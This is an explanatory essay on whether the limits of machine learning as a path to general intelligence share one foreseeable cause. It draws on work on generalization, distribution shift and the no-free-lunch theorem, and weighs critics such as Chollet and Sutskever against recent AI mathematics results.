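# Do the shortfalls of learning from data as a route to general intelligence have a common, foreseeable cause?

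## How machines learn from data, and where they are said to fall short

Learning from data means fitting a software system's behaviour to examples or feedback instead of writing its rules by hand. The approach goes back at least to the perceptron, a machine the New York Times reported on in 1958. Its inventor, Frank Rosenblatt, predicted that later versions would recognize people and translate speech instantly, and both predictions have since come true. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) recounts that many researchers in Rosenblatt's time instead put their hopes in programs that manipulate symbols by hand-written rules, and that machine learning boomed only after work on those programs had stalled.

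It is less settled whether learning from data can also produce general intelligence, the ability to acquire and use skills across the range of tasks that people can master. Critics point to several shortfalls, where these systems do worse than a capable person at something general intelligence seems to require. Some critics trace the shortfalls to a single cause that anyone who understood the method could have foreseen. Others reply that the shortfalls have separate causes, are temporary, or have already disappeared. The method is simple enough to explain with one example.

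### Fitting a network to examples

François Chollet, who wrote the Keras programming library, uses handwritten digits as an example in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*. The data set, MNIST, has 60,000 greyscale training images of 28 by 28 pixels, each labelled with a digit from 0 to 9. The task is to work out the right label from an image's 784 brightness values.

Chollet's network for this has two layers. The first has 512 units, or "neurons". Each unit multiplies the 784 brightness values by 784 numbers of its own, adds up the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. The second layer has ten units, one per digit, which combine the 512 outputs in much the same way, and a final step turns their ten sums into probabilities. The multipliers are the network's weights. There are 407,050 of them, counting one constant that each unit adds to its sum, and everything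 the network does depends on their values.

At the start the weights are random, and so is the output. Training needs a measure of how bad an output is, and that measure is the loss. A common choice for a single image is

loss = −ln(probability that the network gives to the correct digit)

which comes to 2.3 when the probability is 0.1, to about 0.1 when it is 0.9, and to zero at certainty. Calculus then gives the slope of the loss for each weight, that is, whether a slightly larger value would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. The training program moves every weight a little way downhill:

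new weight = old weight − step size × slope

This is gradient descent, and training repeats it many times, without anyone writing down that an 8 has two loops. One short run in the book keeps back a fifth of the images and averages the loss over batches of 128. With these settings, a pass through the remaining 48,000 images makes 375 adjustments, and ten passes make 3,750.

A low loss on the training images is weak evidence that a network will classify new images correctly. Chollet shuffles the labels at random, so that a picture of a 3 may carry the label 7, and trains the network again. The training loss still falls, because a network of this size can store individual images, but its performance on images outside the training set does not improve at all. Engineers must therefore hold out some cases from training to test generalization, meaning correct performance on cases that were not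 among the training examples.

Practitioners hold out a validation set to choose between variants of the network. Repeatedly picking the variant that scores best is itself a kind of fitting, so they also hold out a test set for one final measurement. The University of Edinburgh course notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* describe a contestant who reached second place on a competition's public leaderboard but fell below one of the available baselines when a second test set decided the final ranking.

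When the labels are correct, the digit network does generalize, which Chollet attributes mostly to the data. There are 256 to the power of 784 possible images of this size. Hardly any look like digits, and those that do form a connected family, in which one digit can be turned into another through small changes that keep the image digit-like throughout. A new 4 will therefore usually lie close to the 4s in the training data, or between them, so the network can interpolate. How it fills the gaps also depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit the examples.

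### What a test score covers

The training distribution, p, is the range of situations, with their frequencies, from which the training examples come. Engineers want to know the generalization error, which is the average loss over all the cases p could produce, weighted by their probability. Nobody can calculate this error because nobody knows p, but the average loss on a test set provides an estimate. If the test cases also come from p, the estimate is unbiased, which means that it may be too high or too low on a given test set but is right on average.

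That proviso matters a great deal. Suppose a firm applies the digit network to photographs of house numbers, which follow a different distribution, q. Images that almost never occur under p contribute almost nothing to the error under p, so changing the network's output on all of them would leave the test score unchanged. Two networks with the same excellent score may therefore agree on scanned digits and disagree on house numbers. Either might work perfectly well on the photographs, but the score is no reason to expect that or to choose one network over the other.

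University of Edinburgh students learn that the same-distribution assumption is "usually wrong, because the world will change". Theoretical guarantees also depend on this assumption. Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of when fitting works, can show that a network's error on future cases will be at most its training error plus a term that shrinks as the number of examples grows relative to the network's flexibility. The proof requires every case, past and future, to be drawn independently from the same distribution. When this condition fails, Schölkopf and von Kügelgen write, "all bets are off". Their example is a vision system that normally recognizes cows with high accuracy but may miss one on a beach, because few of the training photographs show cows on beaches.

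A model that scores well can mislead even when the data it is used on resemble the data it learned from. The Edinburgh notes cite a medical case in which models fitted to data on pneumonia patients linked asthma to lower risk. The pattern was in the records, but it came from how patients had entered the data. It would have been dangerous for a doctor to conclude that asthma itself lowers risk.

### From digits to language models

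A language model is trained by the same procedure on a far larger scale. In the first stage, pretraining, the examples are stretches of text, and the label for each is the word that came next. The loss is again minus the logarithm of a probability. For "The capital of France is", it is the probability that the model gives to the word that followed in the source. Strictly, the units are tokens, which can be fragments of words. Because the text supplies its own labels, the number of examples can be enormous. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts, pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Most leading models are transformers, networks that use a mechanism called attention to give more influence to the most relevant parts of the input.

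The result is a base model, which continues text but is not yet much of an assistant. Developers then fine-tune it to imitate selected examples. They also apply reinforcement learning, in which a person or program rates the model's own outputs and training adjusts the weights to make highly rated outputs more probable. The ratings may reflect human preferences or, in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, correctness in fields such as mathematics and programming. Developers have also trained "reasoning" models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. By early 2026, gains were coming increasingly from this later training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from size alone. Much of the criticism of learning from data predates that shift.

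A model's weights usually stay fixed once it is in use, but it can still adapt to its input. If a user defines three invented words and asks for a sentence that uses them, a good model will produce one. This is called in-context learning, and people disagree about how significant it is. In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet argues that the model is only retrieving small text-processing routines that it stored during training, and that it fails when none of them fits. Developers also work around fixed weights by attaching databases of recent facts, fine-tuning again after release, and using test-time training, in which the system adjusts some of its weights on the examples in the task itself.

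### The alleged shortfalls

*Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019), by the research group AI Impacts, is a broad list of published arguments that techniques already known at the time, with no "qualitatively new ideas", will not lead to machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. One argument is that intelligence may rest on innate knowledge that nobody can feasibly train, evolve or write into a machine. Another is that training to human level may take more data than anyone can obtain.

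Six more concern capacities that current methods supposedly cannot deliver: causal models of the world, compositionality (systematically building new meanings from known parts), abstract symbolic rules, hierarchical structure such as that of sentences, the transfer of lessons from one task to another, and common sense. The remaining three are based on the historical record instead of the methods. Old goals such as dexterous robot arms were still unmet, earlier researchers had wrongly expected the methods of their own day to succeed, and some fields have taken centuries to figure out.

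AI Impacts included in its catalogue any argument that sounded plausible or that other researchers seemed to take seriously. It took no position on the arguments' relative strength, and it cited works whether or not they reached the pessimistic conclusion. The catalogue is therefore good evidence of what people were arguing in 2019, but not that they were right. AI Impacts also remarked that some of the challenges "might be special instances of more general challenges", which bears directly on whether the shortfalls have a common cause. Several entries cite *Deep Learning*, a 2018 critique by the psychologist Gary Marcus, which set out ten limits of the technique and argued that reaching general intelligence requires other techniques as well.

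Six complaints, some from the catalogue and some more recent, come up again and again:

- Data hunger. Gradient descent needs many orders of magnitude more data than a person does, according to Chollet, who imagines a network learning to land a rocket on the moon from thousands or millions of trial launches. People with a theory of physics need one or a few.
- Failure on new combinations. A system may cope with each part of a problem and go wrong when the parts meet in an unfamiliar arrangement.
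- Shortcuts, which are rules that work on the training distribution but are not the rules the designers intended. For a few months after its release ChatGPT answered that ten kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers. The web is full of the trick question in which both weights are one kilo.
- Invented facts. Language models sometimes produce false statements in the same fluent style as true ones, and the usual word for these is "hallucinations".
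- Confusion of correlation with cause. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen describe two genes whose activity tracks a trait equally closely. Switching off the first weakens the trait, because that gene causes it; switching off the second does nothing, because the gene and the trait merely share a cause. The measurements alone look the same.
- No learning after training. With fixed weights, nothing that happens in use leaves a lasting trace in the network, however often a user corrects the same mistake.

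The 2019 catalogue does not include two shortfalls: that models invent facts, and that they stop learning after training. These omissions may mean little, because its compilers started from criticisms they already knew and searched outwards. Still, they are a reason not to assume that critics at the time had identified every shortfall.

### What systems could do by December 2026

The six items are not a reliable guide to what current systems can do. In *The limitations of deep learning, and its future*, Chollet (2017) wrote that a deep learning model could not be trained to turn a product description into working code, even with millions of examples. By early 2026, coding assistants were in wide use, and AI agents (models that plan and act through software tools) were completing a variety of programming tasks with limited oversight.

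Progress in mathematics was even faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence from before December 2025, listed problems that "require novel insight or heavy compositional reasoning" among those that most experts thought general-purpose AI could not solve. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had found a new result related to the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, but could not resolve the hypothesis itself. Scientific American's article *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the hypothesis as "no closer to being solved".

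On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Alpöge had found it working with Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September. In October it published 377 further results, most of them from a single prompt, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

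Results like these are hard to reconcile with a flat claim that such systems can only replay what they have stored, but they are weaker evidence against the other shortfalls on the list. The Riemann proof took months of repeated work under an expert's guidance. Software can also check mathematical answers exactly, which makes mathematics unusually well suited to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A proof does not show how much text the model needed beforehand or whether its weights changed afterwards. Nor do the mathematical results bear on other entries in the safety report's table, including household work by robots, text reliably free of false statements, and equal performance in languages with little presence online.

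## What a common and foreseeable cause would be

The six shortfalls of learning from data could have one cause, six causes or something in between. A common cause is one factor that produces several of the shortfalls, so that changing it would change all of those. The definition is strict because a single description can easily cover all six without identifying anything that produces them.

### One cause or one description

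"It fails on new things" describes errors without explaining them. The phrase is true of a vision system that misses a cow on a beach and of a chatbot that misjudges the weights of steel and feathers, but those errors could still have different causes. Similarly, if three cars won't start because one has a flat battery, another has an empty tank and the third has a broken starter motor, no single repair will get them all moving.

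Different faults can also produce the same symptom. A language model may give the wrong date of birth for a person because the date hardly ever appeared in its training text, and the wrong answer to a weight puzzle because it learned a shortcut from many similar puzzles. In both cases the user sees a fluent but false sentence. More training text about the person would probably correct the date but not the answer to the puzzle.

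Other shortfalls may go together only because one generation of systems happened to have them all. The chatbots of 2023 needed vast amounts of text for training, and their weights stayed fixed in use. Developers could let the weights keep changing after release without reducing the amount of text needed beforehand, so finding both shortfalls in the same systems is not alone evidence that they are linked.

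To tell a common cause from these lookalikes, an experimenter can change the suspected factor, hold everything else steady, and see whether the shortfalls shrink together. If only some shrink, the factor is at most a cause of those. Shortfalls with separate remedies can still have a common cause, just as one infection can cause a fever and a sore throat that different medicines relieve. The factor must also be narrow enough that changing it leaves a working learner. "Because it learns from data" would pass this test too easily, since a digit network without learning loses its abilities along with its characteristic mistakes.

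In *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026) make the narrow, testable claim that the limitations of current systems are "manifestations of a single architectural choice", the choice to keep reasoning, purpose and knowledge in the same weights. Training that adds a new fact may then damage a reasoning skill that depends on those weights. The researchers trace this choice to psychology. In their account, reinforcement learning inherited the behaviourists' neglect of what happens inside the learner, and deep learning inherited the cognitivists' difficulty observing mental representations. Methods that build complex skills from simple ones inherited the constructivists' failure to specify how the building works.

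The proposed remedy, ReSynth, puts the three functions into separate modules, which is the kind of change the test requires. So far ReSynth is only a design, and the cited experiments used other modular networks. Those networks forget less when they learn tasks in sequence, combine learned rules better and need fewer examples. These results are some evidence that three of the shortfalls are linked, but they do not cover invented facts or confusing correlation with cause.

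Eponon and colleagues regard chain-of-thought prompting, document retrieval and training on human feedback as patches. They borrow a comparison with astronomy from the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa. Mercury and Venus never appear opposite the Sun. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, had to add a special assumption to explain this, whereas in Copernicus's system it follows from the layout of the orbits. But the comparison is about what makes a good explanation, and a patched machine may still work well. Aizawa also found the same weakness in programs that manipulate symbols by rule. A programmer can write one that represents "John loves Mary" but cannot represent "Mary loves John", so the missing guarantee is not unique to learning from data.

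### Foresight and hindsight

A failure was foreseeable if someone could have derived it from the supposed cause before anybody observed it, and specifically enough that the claim could have turned out wrong. Nobody need have done so, although a dated forecast is the best evidence that it was possible. In the traditional terms given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), a consequence of a theory is a prediction if nobody had verified it when the theory was constructed, and an accommodation if somebody had. Predictivists hold that a successful prediction supports a theory more strongly than an accommodation does. One reason to agree is that a theorist who knows the results can adjust the theory until it fits, much as Chollet's digit network fitted shuffled labels.

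Neural models' persistent difficulty with ARC, a set of abstract puzzles that Chollet introduced in 2019, was already well known when Eponon and colleagues wrote in 2026 that it "is precisely what the present analysis predicts", so their claim could be hindsight. The older argument they build on is better evidence of foresight, because Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made it in 1988, long before large language models. They argued that nothing in a network of weighted connections guarantees that a system able to think one thought can also think others made by rearranging its parts.

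Some forecasts are too vague to be refuted. "Deep learning will hit a wall," for example, gives no task or date. Chollet's 2017 claim about turning product descriptions into working code was more informative because it named a task, so it could be tested and turned out to be wrong. A forecast can also be right by luck. Someone who expected every AI project to disappoint would often have been right without knowing anything about gradient descent. A true forecast therefore shows foresight only if the failure follows from the proposed cause.

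### Three strengths of claim

"Learning from data cannot produce general intelligence" may mean that it is impossible in principle, that it would take more data than anyone can obtain, or that present methods do not achieve it. A single success would refute the claim of impossibility. Data that is easier to obtain or a more efficient learner could overturn the claim about quantity. If a new method succeeded, the claim about present methods would still be true but irrelevant.

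Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue for impossibility. People and their surroundings, they say, form a system that is not ergodic. In an ergodic system, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking across all possible cases. They illustrate the opposite with a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6 each round, with equal probability:

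average across players: (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05

typical growth for one player: √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95

The players' average wealth grows by 5% a round, but almost all of them head towards ruin. Landgrebe and Smith argue that if human behaviour is non-ergodic, past data never adequately represent future situations, and low training error gives "no guarantee as to future performance".

Showing that a system has no guarantee of working is much weaker than predicting that it will fail, since systems without guarantees often work. The gamble is also easy to learn, because its odds and multipliers never change and a few hundred rounds would reveal them. Landgrebe and Smith reply that such a simple example does not generalize to real complex systems, so their conclusion depends on the further claim that nobody will ever model those systems well enough. *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level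 Logical Reasoning* (2026) makes the narrower claim that no training data contain enough information for a system to master even one valid type of syllogism at the level of symbolic logic.

Claims about obtainable data depend on what kind of data a learner gets. In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) blame unsound reasoning on the statistical approach, which aims for a low average error, whereas deduction requires a right answer to every valid question. They prove that even for a simple family of rules, learners pick up shortcuts unless someone tailors the learner and the data to the task or supplies "an exorbitant number of training examples". They also prove that a few well-chosen examples can be enough. For a rule with d yes-or-no inputs, some set of at most 2d + 2 examples always lets one standard method recover the rule perfectly. With 100 inputs, that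 is at most 202 examples out of about 10 to the power of 30 possible ones. However, the teacher must already know the rule to choose them.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and later founder of Safe Superintelligence, makes a claim only about present methods. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that this is "a very fundamental thing". He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Both men expected the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thought that models resemble the first. He also wondered whether the difficulty of getting AI to learn and pursue human values was another case of unreliable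 generalization.

Sutskever takes human learning as proof that a remedy exists. Evolution may have prepared people for seeing and moving, he said, but hardly for mathematics or programming, which are too recent. He concluded that people must have a better general way of learning. The argument is suggestive, although people may do mathematics with abilities that evolved for other purposes. He also allowed that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which would make human learning harder to copy. He forecast that a system that learns as well as a person would take 5 to 20 years.

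"Generalizes worse" is a weak candidate for a common cause because it means nearly the same thing as "does worse on new things". Sutskever told Patel that he had views on the missing principle but could not discuss them freely. Until somebody states the principle, nobody can test it by changing it and observing the effect. In August 2026, his company was possibly about to present a product, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

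His forecast also became harder to refute. In the interview, he expected current approaches to "go some distance and then peter out". The Decoder (2025) reported that he clarified days later that scaling would keep bringing improvements and not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing. Hardly any improvement short of general intelligence could count against the later forecast.

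### The argument in four steps

The case for a common and foreseeable cause, in its general form, runs as follows:

1. A learner is constrained only where its examples and built-in assumptions fix an answer.
2. General intelligence needs right answers in other situations as well.
3. Neither the assumptions in current systems nor more data supply those answers.
4. Anyone who understood the method could therefore have known beforehand that it would fail there.

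**Where a learner is constrained.** The digit networks that may disagree about house numbers are an example, and the no-free-lunch theorem states the general point mathematically. But "constrained" is ambiguous. A trained network produces some output for every input, so in one sense its examples, design and random starting weights constrain it everywhere. The premise has to mean that they fix the right answer. But if we can only tell whether the learner's assumptions cover a case by checking whether the network gets it right, the premise is true by definition and predicts nothing. To make predictions from it, we need an independent description of what the learner assumes.

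**What general intelligence needs.** People also fail far from their experience. *General agents contain world models* (2025) concludes that the ability of "any agent, natural or artificial" to generalize depends on how well it can learn the workings of the world. Sutskever told Patel that even a human being is not an AGI, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. He added that hunger is a poor guide where food is plentiful. If the standard is what people can master, general intelligence cannot require right answers everywhere. Someone defending the premise might say that general intelligence requires quick recovery, as when a teenager learns to drive in ten hours. That is reasonable, but it changes the premise from one about right answers to one about sample efficiency.

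The premise is most convincing for deduction, where rules define the right answer to every well-formed question. When examples alone define it, as in speech recognition, György and colleagues accept that no learner can generalize to arbitrary new data. Even for deduction, their standard of being correct on all inputs is one that people don't meet, since people make mistakes in long multiplication on paper. Eponon and colleagues assume that important problems will increasingly require systematically recombining known parts, which they concede is "an empirical bet, not a settled fact".

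*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* (Thomas, 2025) argues that progress toward AGI is "theory-limited rather than data- or scale-limited". A network's design, vocabulary and maximum input length determine its hypothesis space, the set of input-output rules it could follow under some setting of its weights. Training can only select a rule from this set. If every rule in the set gets a case wrong, more examples will not help, and Thomas calls the error "unreachable". He compares language models to pocket calculators, whose circuits contain knowledge but cannot revise it. In his view, general intelligence requires a system that can invent new kinds of hypothesis and criticize them. He assumes that such a machine is possible in principle, so he is more optimistic than Landgrebe and Smith.

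A fixed hypothesis space may still be big enough. Landgrebe and Smith themselves accept, citing theorems about neural networks, that "representational capacity is not the bottleneck". Those theorems allow a network to be as wide as necessary, so they do not show what a network of a given size can represent. The fact that a network's design is fixed does not show this either.

Thomas also argues that models seem to create knowledge because a person steers the conversation, criticizes the answers and keeps the good ones. This explanation fits the expert-guided Riemann proof better than it fits OpenAI's results from single prompts, although people may still have chosen which of those results to publish.

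An experiment by György and colleagues is direct evidence against the premise. The task is to decide whether a statement follows from a list of simple rules and facts, and such problems are generated in two standard ways. Earlier researchers had found that a network trained on problems generated one way reached near-perfect accuracy on them but did not generalize to the other kind. György and colleagues trained a network to write out each deduction before answering. Its accuracy was 1.0 on the kind it had trained on and 0.999 on the other. Changing the content of the training examples corrected nearly all the errors, without any new theory of intelligence. György and colleagues stress that 0.999 is still not exact, which matters if a rare mistake could be catastrophic. They also grant that the usual cycle of testing and retraining may remove the embarrassing errors for most practical purposes.

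*Why Code, Why Now* (2026) attributes the obstacle to the tasks rather than the learner. It argues that learning from code improves predictably with scale because of how code structures information, and that the domains that remain unsolved lack a structure that supports learning. If so, more data would help in some fields but not in others.

Even if all the premises are true, they imply only that a system has gaps, not where it starts to fail. In 2017 the same reasoning applied to writing software and to doing housework with a robot. AI has since advanced much further at writing software, but nobody could have deduced that from the premises in 2017.

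Forecasting a particular failure also requires a measure of how much a task differs from the training data, and an estimate of how quickly accuracy falls as that difference grows. For simple learning problems, György and colleagues derive something similar, a minimum number of examples that depends on the rule and the training distribution. With fewer examples, a learner judged by its worst case does no better than guessing. The calculation would be far harder for a language model, because nobody can write down the distribution its training text came from or a single rule it is supposed to learn.

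## Why examples alone never settle the answer

The case for a common cause began with the premise that a learner is constrained only where its examples and built-in assumptions determine the answer. In small problems, we can count exactly how many possibilities the examples leave open.

Suppose that a rule assigns one of k labels to each of n possible inputs, and that a learner has seen the correct labels of m of them. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give the count:

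number of rules that fit every example = kⁿ⁻ᵐ

Examples underdetermine an answer when at least two rules fit all of them but disagree about some other input. If every possible rule is counted, this happens whenever the examples leave out any input, and equal numbers of the remaining rules assign each label to that input. Each new example divides the number of remaining rules by k, the number of possible labels, but in realistic problems an enormous number still fit because the examples cover so few of the possible inputs. MNIST's training images, for instance, are a negligible share of all possible images of their size.

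In one of Ebtekar and colleagues' examples, inputs and labels are whole numbers from 0 to 18, and arithmetic wraps round at 19 as a clock's does at 12. The learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The rule most people would guess, that every number goes to itself, fits these examples and sends 0 to 0. The rule x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fits them just as well, because the product is zero for all three, but it sends 0 to 9. About 288 quintillion rules fit the three examples, and about 15 quintillion of them give each possible answer for 0.

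A learner prefers the first rule because of its inductive bias. Bias in this sense is not a fault. In a neural network, it comes from the arrangement of the layers, the starting weights and the training procedure, whether or not anyone chose them to favor a particular rule.

Philosophers recognized this problem long before computers existed. In 1739 David Hume argued that nobody can justify predictions from experience without circular reasoning, since arguing that the future will resemble the past because it always has assumes the conclusion. In the twentieth century Nelson Goodman added that any record of the past fits many patterns, so the instruction to expect the pattern to continue doesn't determine what to predict. He called an object "grue" if someone observes it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every green emerald examined before that date is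 also grue, so the same observations fit both the prediction that the first emerald examined after that date will be green and the prediction that it will be blue.

### Eight kinds of oatmeal

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) give a small example with oatmeal in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes 2³ = 8 kinds of bowl. Each kind is either tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for which kinds are tasty.

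Suppose that someone tries six kinds and likes none of them, and that the two untried kinds are both hot and bright. Four rules still fit:

| Rule that fits the six results | Hot, bright, smelly | Hot, bright, not smelly | Score for guessing "not tasty" twice | Score for guessing "tasty", then "not tasty" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never tasty | not tasty | not tasty | 1 | ½ |
| Tasty only if hot, bright and smelly | tasty | not tasty | ½ | 1 |
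| Tasty only if hot, bright and not smelly | not tasty | tasty | ½ | 0 |
| Tasty whenever hot and bright | tasty | tasty | 0 | ½ |
| Average | | | ½ | ½ |

The other two possible pairs of guesses also average one half. A neural network and a coin toss must each produce one of these four pairs, so neither can do better than one half on average. If the first six bowls had turned out differently, four other rules would have fitted and the arithmetic would have been the same, so the average over all 256 rules is also one half.

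### The general theorem

The physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert proved the general result, known as the no-free-lunch theorem. If all rules are equally likely and error is measured only on inputs outside the training set, every learner has the same expected error, which is one half when there are two labels. Testing only on unseen inputs excludes answers a learner could have memorized.

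One consequence is that choosing the method that does best on held-out examples, known as cross-validation, works no better on unseen cases than choosing the method that does worst, when results are averaged over all rules. Wolpert (1996) made this comparison in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, calling the second practice "anti-cross-validation".

This sounds absurd because nobody believes that all rules are equally likely. If they were, the label of every unseen input would be a separate fair coin toss, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that assuming this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Chollet created much the same situation when he shuffled the digit labels, and his network learned nothing that helped with new images.

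Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, replies that he uses equal likelihood as a mathematical tool and does not recommend it as a description of the world. His underlying formula allows for any probabilities:

expected score = sum over all rules of (probability of the rule × learner's score on it)

If "never tasty" has a probability of 0.7 and the other three rules 0.1 each, guessing "not tasty" twice has an expected score of 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × ½ + 0.1 × ½ + 0.1 × 0 = 0.8, while guessing "tasty" twice scores 0.2. Swapping the probabilities of "never tasty" and "tasty whenever hot and bright" also swaps the two scores. So anyone who objects that real rules are not equally likely also needs some reason to think that the learner favors the likely ones.

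Wolpert holds that whoever uses the learner must show this. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the burden is Wolpert's, because he has not justified assuming equal likelihood, and they doubt that a probability distribution over all learning problems means anything. They accept a weaker theorem that needs no such distribution: for any learner that works from data alone, there is a problem on which it does badly and some other learner does well. The oatmeal example shows why, because whatever two guesses a learner makes, one of the four rules makes both wrong, and a learner that always outputs that rule gets both bowls right.

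The theorem does not contradict the guarantees of statistical learning theory. An engineer can keep the gap between training error and error on new cases small by restricting the learner to a small family of rules, but the theory doesn't identify the right family. In the arithmetic with 19 numbers, there are 361 straight-line rules ax + b. There are also 361 rules of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, including the odd rule that sends 0 to 9. Both families are small enough to keep the gap down, but if every number really goes to itself, the second will usually fit even the training examples badly.

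### Compressible data and simple rules

A more optimistic reply starts from what real data are like. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) measure the structure in data by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. A million labels that all read "not tasty" need only a very short program, while a million coin tosses almost certainly need one about as long as the list. Nearly all possible lists are patternless, since at most one in 524,288 can be shortened by 20 bits or more.

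The theorem therefore averages almost entirely over patternless data, but real data have patterns. A trained network can compress labels, because the more probability it gives to the correct ones, the fewer bits it takes to record them. Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of a range of image collections and tables this way, including the size of the network in the total. The savings on the image collections were large enough to rule out, with extremely high confidence, that the labelling rules had been drawn at random from all possible rules.

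Compressible data help only a learner that favours compressible rules, as neural networks seem to do. Goldblum and colleagues took tables on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, turned each row into a small picture with one pixel per column, and trained an image-recognition network on the pictures. The network is designed for images in which neighbouring pixels are related, which is meaningless for such tables, but it still predicted well on rows it had not been trained on. They also measured the probabilities that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned to number sequences produced by short arithmetic formulas. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula for a sequence grew longer, and the largest version of the model favoured simple sequences more than much smaller versions did.

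GPT-3 could have learned that preference from its training text, so an experiment that included an untrained network is more informative. With random weights, GPT-2, an earlier model, produced repetitive ten-symbol sequences such as 0101010101 far more often than irregular ones. Training on text strengthened the tendency.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, draws a design principle from such results: let the learner represent almost any rule, but make complicated rules costly. His simplest example fits a curve w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … to points by minimizing

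loss = misfit + w₀² + γw₁² + γ²w₂² + …, with γ greater than 1

Each higher power of x carries a larger penalty than the one before, so fitting the formula to points on a straight line gives a nearly straight line, even if the formula includes powers up to x¹⁵. In Wilson's tests on three kinds of curve, this penalized formula did at least as well as unpenalized formulas going up to x² and x¹⁵, at every amount of data tested. Large neural networks appear to be similarly biased toward simplicity without an explicit penalty. After training, they can be compressed into less memory than smaller networks, though Wilson calls the reason an open question.

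Simplicity also brings a guarantee. If K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the trained network and n is the number of examples, then with probability 1 − δ

error on new cases ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

This type of bound depends on how far the network can be compressed, not on how many weights it has. For one network with millions of weights, trained to sort small photographs into ten classes, such a bound put the error at no more than 16.6%, with 95% confidence.

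Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a single flexible learner with a bias toward simple rules can serve many domains. Recent history supports them, since transformers have replaced the separate hand-designed algorithms once used for image recognition and text analysis. But the guarantee holds only if the new cases come from the same distribution as the examples. It explains why a network trained on scanned digits succeeds on more scanned digits, but it doesn't cover house numbers, and many of the alleged shortfalls involve this kind of change. Several rules may also be equally simple, since "never tasty" and "tasty whenever hot and bright" are both short.

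### Simple in which language?

Ebtekar and colleagues accept these findings but ask, "low complexity relative to what, and why?" The length of a program depends on the programming language, and a language with a one-word name for the odd cubic rule would make that rule the simple choice. The same is true in Goodman's puzzle. In a language whose basic colour words were "grue" and its opposite, the definition of "green" would need a date.

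Past success cannot settle which language to use either. If we replace inputs with whole problems, and labels with the correct rules for those problems, the same count shows that solved problems leave every rule possible for the next one. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary population in which each creature follows a fixed rule and dies at its first wrong answer. If all rules are equally common at the start, the survivors of three days of tests do no better than chance on the fourth day. Evolution therefore also needs a favourable starting point, whatever assumptions people are now born with.

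Their own answer relies on Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that considers every possible program and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. They let these programs use all the information at hand, such as existing software and data. They prove that a rival method can predict better only to the extent that its code contains extra information about the data it must predict. The ideal method may still be inaccurate in some worlds, but no rival without such information could do much better. No computer can run the method, and the evidence that current networks approximate it is preliminary.

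This dispute is about whether anyone can justify trusting simplicity. The experiments still explain why networks have generalized as well as they have on the data people actually collect.

### What anyone could have foreseen

Some writers use the theorem to argue against the idea of general intelligence itself. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that every claim to learn in general assumes some structured range of tasks. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), by Goldfeder, Wyder, the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun and colleagues, argues that people are not general either and handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind objected that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that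 the theorem constrains any practical, finite system.

Hassabis's distinction is useful here because nearly all the problems outside the sliver are patternless tables that no learner could master from a sample, so a system that fails at them does no worse than a person. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. That would follow if learning one task never helped with another, but the structure that Goldblum and colleagues found across unrelated data sets suggests that it often does.

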